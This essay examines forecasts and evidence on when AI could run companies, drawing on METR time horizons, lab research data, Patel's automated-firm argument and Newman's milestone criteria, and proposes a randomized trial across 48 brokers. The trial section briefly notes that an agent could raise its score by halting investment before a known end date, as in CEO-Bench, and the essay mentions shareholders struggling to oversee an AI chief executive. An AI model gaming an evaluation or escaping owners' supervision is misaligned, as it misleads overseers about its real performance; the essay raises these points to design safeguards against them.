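The 15-year gap between the forecasts for the two valuations probably has a similar cause. Trillion-dollar companies may be harder to run, but there are also very few of them, and their shareholders have more to lose.

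In Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025), 60 forecasters put the chance of such a company before 2030 at 6 percent. The company could still have a human in charge. The forecast depends partly on how much of a founder's work AI agents can do and on how much investors will pay for start-ups.

Forecasts of general AI leave out whether owners would be willing to let AI manage their organizations, but they concern a different ability from management. General AI could be defined as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

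An AI system that met this definition could do a managing director's job, but a hospital would still need people or robots to wash patients. The definition also demands more than running a company does. A bed factory's manager doesn't need to outperform nearly every physicist and lawyer, so AI could become capable of the job well before it counted as general.

In June 2026 about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI on 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a short list of tests, none of which involves management.

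### Seven doublings to a working year

Other forecasts extrapolate from time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays specialists to do most of its tasks and times them, then has each AI agent try every task six times. It fits a curve of success against task length to find the length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than the specialist.

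By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for these tasks to measure well, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It gives no success rate, so 16 hours is still the safer starting point.

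Doubling 16 hours seven times gives 2,048 hours, or about one working year. The table shows when models would reach 2,000 hours at three rates of doubling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, or one about every seven months.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | One every 3.6 months | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
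|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, May 2026 | 7.0 | June 2028 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | May 2028 | July 2028 | December 2029 |

The calculation's target of 2,000 hours is a guess, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI will run companies from 2028. METR counts only work that cannot easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one 1,000-hour task. A firm of 200 people works 400,000 hours a year, but different people can do most of that work separately. Seven doublings might be enough if running the firm is like one manager's year of connected decisions, but it would take almost 15 if all 400,000 hours depended on one another. If good records let an agent treat each week as a fresh task, the best models may already be close.

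A 50 percent success rate is also far too low for a company. A manager with an even chance of ruining the firm each year has a 3 percent chance of keeping it alive for five years. A 95 percent chance would require 99 percent reliability each year. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of about four hours at 80 percent. Starting from four hours instead of 16 adds two doublings.

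METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If agents' horizon in management is a hundredth of their horizon in software, they need 6.6 more doublings in management to reach the same horizon, or more than two years at four months per doubling. METR also times specialists who start with little knowledge of the project, like new employees. A director who has spent ten years at the bed factory might settle a question in an hour that would take a newcomer a week.

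In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR also acknowledges. In the tasks, a program scores the answers, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. A company has competitors, a limited budget and contracts it cannot back out of.

The November update included tasks that require more judgement, and the models did badly on them. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a company's next product is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program with a known fault.

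Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so models passed quickly through that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past the easier range, so their recent pace is a better guide to future progress than the average since 2019.

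Even the starting point is uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent.

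Most of these problems suggest that the dates in the table are too early, but people who expected slow progress have also been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too low. If the reported horizon of a working week is right, the best models reached the top of her range before December.

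### The same technology at work

Records from AI companies' own research give much shorter horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The 50 percent horizon on this work is therefore a few hours, compared with about a week in reports of METR's tests.

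Naam calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks in the OpenAI figure. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also argues that the gap is widening, because the task length for 80 percent success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

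OpenAI's longer tasks suggest a different speed. In both March and October, the success rate fell by ten or 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If that pattern continued, agents in October would have completed about 24 percent of tasks lasting eight to 16 hours, roughly their March rate on tasks a quarter as long. The task length they could handle at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, close to METR's pace. The estimate is rough, partly because researchers may have given agents different kinds of work as the year went on.

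Both findings can be true if agents have improved more at sometimes finishing long tasks than at almost always finishing short ones. A research laboratory gains from occasional success on long tasks because it can discard the failures, but a company that pays wages every Friday and ships orders every day depends more on reliability at short ones.

### Copying the best manager

Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, implies that if AI became able to run companies, competition would leave owners little choice but to replace their human managers, even if they preferred to keep them. Google has about 30,000 middle managers, and its chief executive sees only a summary of what they know. An AI chief executive could replace them all with copies of itself. The copies would share its aims, read every report and customer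 message, and pass what they learned back to the original.

An AI-run firm could also copy itself, because software can run in many places at once. A human firm that does well in one city often fails to repeat its success in another, because the particular people it depends on cannot be in both. Patel expects the firms that copy themselves best to grow by taking business from the others, and their internal coordination costs to fall so far that they become much larger than today's companies.

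Patel is only 25 percent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. The argument also starts from the assumption that AI can do basically anything a person can do, so it is not evidence that such AI is near.

An AI that could read all of a company's records would be a real advantage for a firm of 200 people, whose managing director depends on reports from about 25 managers. But those records leave out much of what employees know. At the bed factory, an experienced welder may be able to tell from a machine's sound that it is about to fail. Until he tells someone or the firm installs a sensor, the AI can't learn this from the records, however many copies of it are running. He may also be less willing to tell a manager he has never met.

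Copies of an AI manager also share its mistakes. If one of 25 human managers trusts a dishonest customer, one department loses money, but 25 copies of an AI manager might all trust him. Anthropic saw a small version of this when its AI chief executive approved most of the shopkeeping agent's requests to be lenient with customers.

The direct savings from replacing managers are modest. If the bed factory's eight directors cost $150,000 each, they account for $1.2 million of the firm's $30 million annual costs. Replacing them with free software would save 4 percent, and a single unsold batch of beds could cost as much. An AI-run firm would therefore gain an advantage mainly by making better decisions, which is the ability AI has so far shown least reliably in the simulated companies and real shops.

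Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. This assumes that more computing keeps producing better decisions. METR tested a related assumption by having six models speed up the training of a small language model, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that AI was better value than people only on smaller budgets. The break-even budget ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. METR tested only one task and calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, but if agents stop finding improvements after spending $3,300, a larger budget would help them little.

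Trust is another obstacle. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a record time horizon will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Some customers will also pay to deal with a person, as bereaved families might at a hospital's front desk. And better management does little to speed an order that is waiting on 40 hours of welding.

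Automation can create work for people too. Every's *Transcript* records a conversation about a firm that automated everything it could and tripled its headcount. One speaker argues that AI makes established expert skills cheap. If every firm can buy those skills, they no longer set a firm apart, and firms may hire people for what the software cannot yet do. A single growing firm is weak evidence, since it might have hired even more people without AI.

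Competition would probably affect firms like the insurance broker fastest, because their work is mostly in their records and their customers can switch at renewal. A hospital is better protected, because patients in an emergency go to the nearest one and a new competitor needs a building, a licence and hundreds of nurses.

Patel also concedes that a very large firm still needs profits and losses to learn when its plans are wrong, and that shareholders would find it hard to supervise an AI chief executive that knew everything about the company while they knew almost nothing. Owners who worry about this might keep human managers even if doing so cost them some money.

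### Is it a good milestone?

In Second Thoughts, Steve Newman gives four criteria for a good AI milestone. It should be clear to judge, indicate real effects on the economy, measure the ability in question directly, and have no trivial solution.

Running an organisation does well as a test on economic effects and directness. Newman's example of an indirect test is the bar exam, which GPT-4 passed although it could not practise law. An AI that runs a bed company at a profit for years has shown directly that it can manage that business.

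The milestone does much worse on clarity, because "a company" could mean the broker or the factory, and "run" could mean for a month or for ten years. It also allows trivial solutions, and Newman cites the example of a 1984 book by a program called Racter, which attracted interest only because a computer had written it. Andon Labs' café has a similar advantage when people buy coffee because they are curious about its AI manager.

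Newman adds that tests based on real work change as AI improves, because people quickly start doing whatever AI makes easy. Once every broker can buy a capable agent, they will all cut their prices, and a profit that would have shown skill in 2026 may become impossible to earn. A fixed profit target would get harder to meet each year. Comparing a firm with similar firms in the same year would avoid this.

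An AI system could pass an easy version of the test without much general ability. Many companies would survive a year with no senior managers, as long as somebody paid the bills and customers renewed out of habit. The fixed program in CEO-Bench earned $15.8 million by following a sensible plan with almost no attention to events. A broker that stayed profitable under AI for a year would therefore prove little unless it did better than a broker that simply kept to its routines. If a factory with experienced foremen did well under AI, the foremen might also deserve part of the credit.

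Passing a harder version of the test would be stronger evidence of AI capability. If the same system took over a broker, a factory and a hospital without being redesigned for each, and kept all three running through a recession, it would be difficult to attribute the result to existing routines or helpful staff.

A fail can be just as misleading, because it may have causes other than bad management. GPT-5.6 Sol could not buy advertisements for its app partly because websites blocked it or its logins failed, and a bank might refuse to lend to an AI-run firm with excellent accounts. Newman expects regulation and general friction to delay the use of AI in many jobs that it could already do. A hospital might fail because its robots could not wash patients, even if every management decision was sound. The test would measure ability only if its organisers recorded the cause of each failure. Even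 a failure caused by bad management would not show that AI was weak at other work, since it could still do most of the company's programming.

### A fair trial

A convincing trial needs many similar firms, because one firm can succeed or fail by luck. An investment group that owned 48 mid-sized insurance brokers could assign them at random to three groups of 16:

- An AI agent makes all the operating decisions, and the employees carry them out.
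- The existing managers stay, with whatever software they normally use, including AI.
- A caretaker keeps last year's plan, adjusting prices and budgets only by a fixed formula.

The group with human managers shows how much output a firm loses when its managers leave. The caretaker group shows how much of the AI agent's success the business would have had without it. Suppose the output of similar brokers differs by about 10 percent for reasons unrelated to who manages them. With 16 firms in each group, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent difference between two groups. For the same chance of detecting a 5 percent difference, it would need about 63 firms in each group.

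The trial should last at least three years, because first-year results depend heavily on the previous managers' decisions. The agent should not know the end date, and an independent valuer should price each firm at the end. Otherwise an agent could raise its score by stopping investment in the final months, as in CEO-Bench. The supplier could upgrade the model on a schedule set in advance, since companies upgrade their software too. The result would then measure the supplier's whole service rather than one model.

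Newman's rules for smaller tests are a useful guide to how much human help to allow. He would let a laundry robot ask the homeowner about as many questions as a house-sitter would, but he would not give an AI novelist a human editor, because that would test the two together. For a company, similar rules might be:

| Human help | Rule |
|---|---|
| Handover from the outgoing managers | One month, as for a new human manager |
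| Lawyers, accountants and consultants | Allowed if the firm pays and they do not take over decisions |
| A director who signs documents and can stop the agent | Allowed, with a record of every change and refusal |
| Employees who depart from an instruction | Allowed, with a record of the reason |
| Engineers who repair the agent's software | Allowed at the firm's expense, but they may not suggest decisions |
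| An adviser who corrects the agent's plans | Not allowed |

An independent panel would estimate the damage each refused or altered instruction would have done if followed as given. If the panel judged that the agent's original orders would have bankrupted four of its 16 firms, the trial's report should include that figure next to the actual results.

The main measure should be the value of what each firm produces for its customers, followed by profit after all costs, including computing. Auditors should check the books against contracts and bank statements. The organisers should also count legal breaches and the customers and employees who leave. They could test the agents in an emergency by cutting off a firm's computer network for a day without warning, with people ready to step in. They should publish the pass mark before the trial starts. A reasonable pass mark would be output less than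 5 percent below that of the human managers, with no more legal breaches than under those managers.

Skyfall plans to buy one business for at most about $1 million and run it for six months, with none of these comparisons. A trial with 48 brokers would cost far more, and an owner would need good results from smaller trials before risking it.

A hospital could not begin this way, but it could first let an agent make decisions on paper while the managers ran the hospital, and ask a panel to compare the two sets of decisions. This would expose dangerous orders before they reached a patient, but it could not show how the agent copes with its own mistakes. If the agent decides on Monday to close a ward and the managers keep it open, those beds are still available on Tuesday. To find out whether the agent could manage the shortage its decision would have caused, the hospital would eventually have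 to let it close the ward.
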